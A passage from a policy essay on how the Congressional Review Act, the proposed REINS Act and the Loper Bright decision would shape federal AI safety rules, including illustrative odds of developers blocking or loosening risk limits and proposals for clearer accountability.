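Congress could in principle use the act against a rule that a captured agency had weakened, but a president rarely signs a resolution against his own agency's rule. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, reports that Biden vetoed every resolution against his administration's rules and that Democrats had not managed to pass one against Trump's. Democrats will control Congress from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president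 can also fire the head of almost any regulatory agency, so he controls both the agency that writes the rule and the veto that protects it.

The effect of canceling a rule also depends on what came before it. If an agency loosened a limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, canceling the new rule would restore the old limit. If the weak rule was the first one, canceling it would leave developers with no limit, and the agency would have to guess how different its next attempt had to be, because the act doesn't define "substantially the same". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* found two cases in which agencies had reissued a disapproved rule.

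Congress has recently applied the act to decisions that nobody had treated as rules. It canceled the California waivers although the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that they weren't rules. In April 2026 both chambers voted to reverse a mining moratorium in Minnesota that was more than three years old. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the 60-day period starts only when the agency sends the action to Congress, so it never ends for an action the agency never sent. In September a federal judge ordered the EPA to stop relabeling other California waivers as rules, but the order did not bind Congress, and on December 2 the Senate listed another resolution against a California standard.

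If an AI agency relied on guidance, Congress could therefore cancel that guidance years later. The center advises agencies to send guidance to Congress as soon as they issue it, because that starts the limited period Congress has to cancel it.

The REINS Act, a Republican proposal, would go further. A rule with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year would take effect only if Congress approved it within 70 legislative days. A safety rule that cost five developers $50 million each would qualify. Members have introduced versions in every Congress since 2009, according to Ballotpedia's *House Judiciary’s budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*. The House has passed several, including one in 2023 by 221 votes to 210, but the Senate has passed none. E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* reports that sponsors failed to get it into the 2025 budget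 law and that the House then put a version into its spending legislation for fiscal 2026.

When Congress does nothing, a base closure goes ahead, but a rule under REINS would fail. A new AI rule would need approval from the agency's leadership, the White House (counted once), the House and the Senate. The invented developer's chance of blocking a rule it disliked would rise from 51% at the agency alone to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Its chance of getting a looser rule would fall from 36% to 13% (0.6⁴), which would help the public only where a limit already existed. But the 2024 version of the bill exempted deregulatory actions, so the developer would keep its 36% chance of loosening a limit and still have a 76% chance of blocking a stricter one, the reverse of what a tighten-only law is meant to achieve.

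### What judges can now overrule

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose an AI law limits the risk of "catastrophic harm" without making clear whether that includes deaths caused by a criminal using the model. The agency decides that such deaths count, and a developer sues. Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won if its reading was reasonable. Now it wins only if the judge thinks its reading is the best one.

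*Loper Bright* also makes an agency's lax reading of a law easier to challenge. In *Chevron*, the Court upheld an interpretation of the Clean Air Act that industry liked and an environmental group opposed. But companies are better placed to use the courts, as the litigation over wood preservatives showed. On balance, *Loper Bright* probably makes protective rules easier to block, mainly when the law is vague.

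*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more room to set a numerical limit than to define the harm it limits. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that *Chevron* never covered choices that Congress expressly leaves to an agency. The Cato Institute notes that the Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that give an agency flexibility. Courts also still defer to an agency's factual findings and to reasonable choices that its record supports, according to CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency told to prevent "unreasonable risk" could therefore defend a limit of 1 in 10,000 more easily than a disputed definition of harm. Congress could also protect the definition by telling the agency to write it, but developers would then lobby the agency over it.

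### Who answers for a disaster?

Dividing a decision can make it hard for voters to know whom to blame. If an AI model causes a disaster under a weak limit, members of Congress can blame the agency for not tightening the limit, and the agency can blame Congress for choosing it. Fiorina thought legislators delegate partly to escape blame in this way. The sponsors of REINS make accountability their main argument. According to the bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), a required vote would make Congress "truly accountable" for the laws people live under. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, objects that the vote would replace scientific judgment with politics.

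Blurred responsibility can be useful. Legislators could accept military base closures partly because they could blame the commission, and without that excuse the bases might have stayed open. But the same excuse would be dangerous if a commission had favored AI developers.

A tighten-only law can keep the two responsibilities separate, because Congress answers for the minimum and the agency for any failure to go further. Voters would still need to know when the agency had considered a stricter limit and rejected it. Congress could require the agency to reconsider the limit every year and publish its decision with reasons, even when it changed nothing. An official who kept the limit at 1 in 1,000 to please a developer would then have to give some other reason under her own name, which safety groups could check against the test results.
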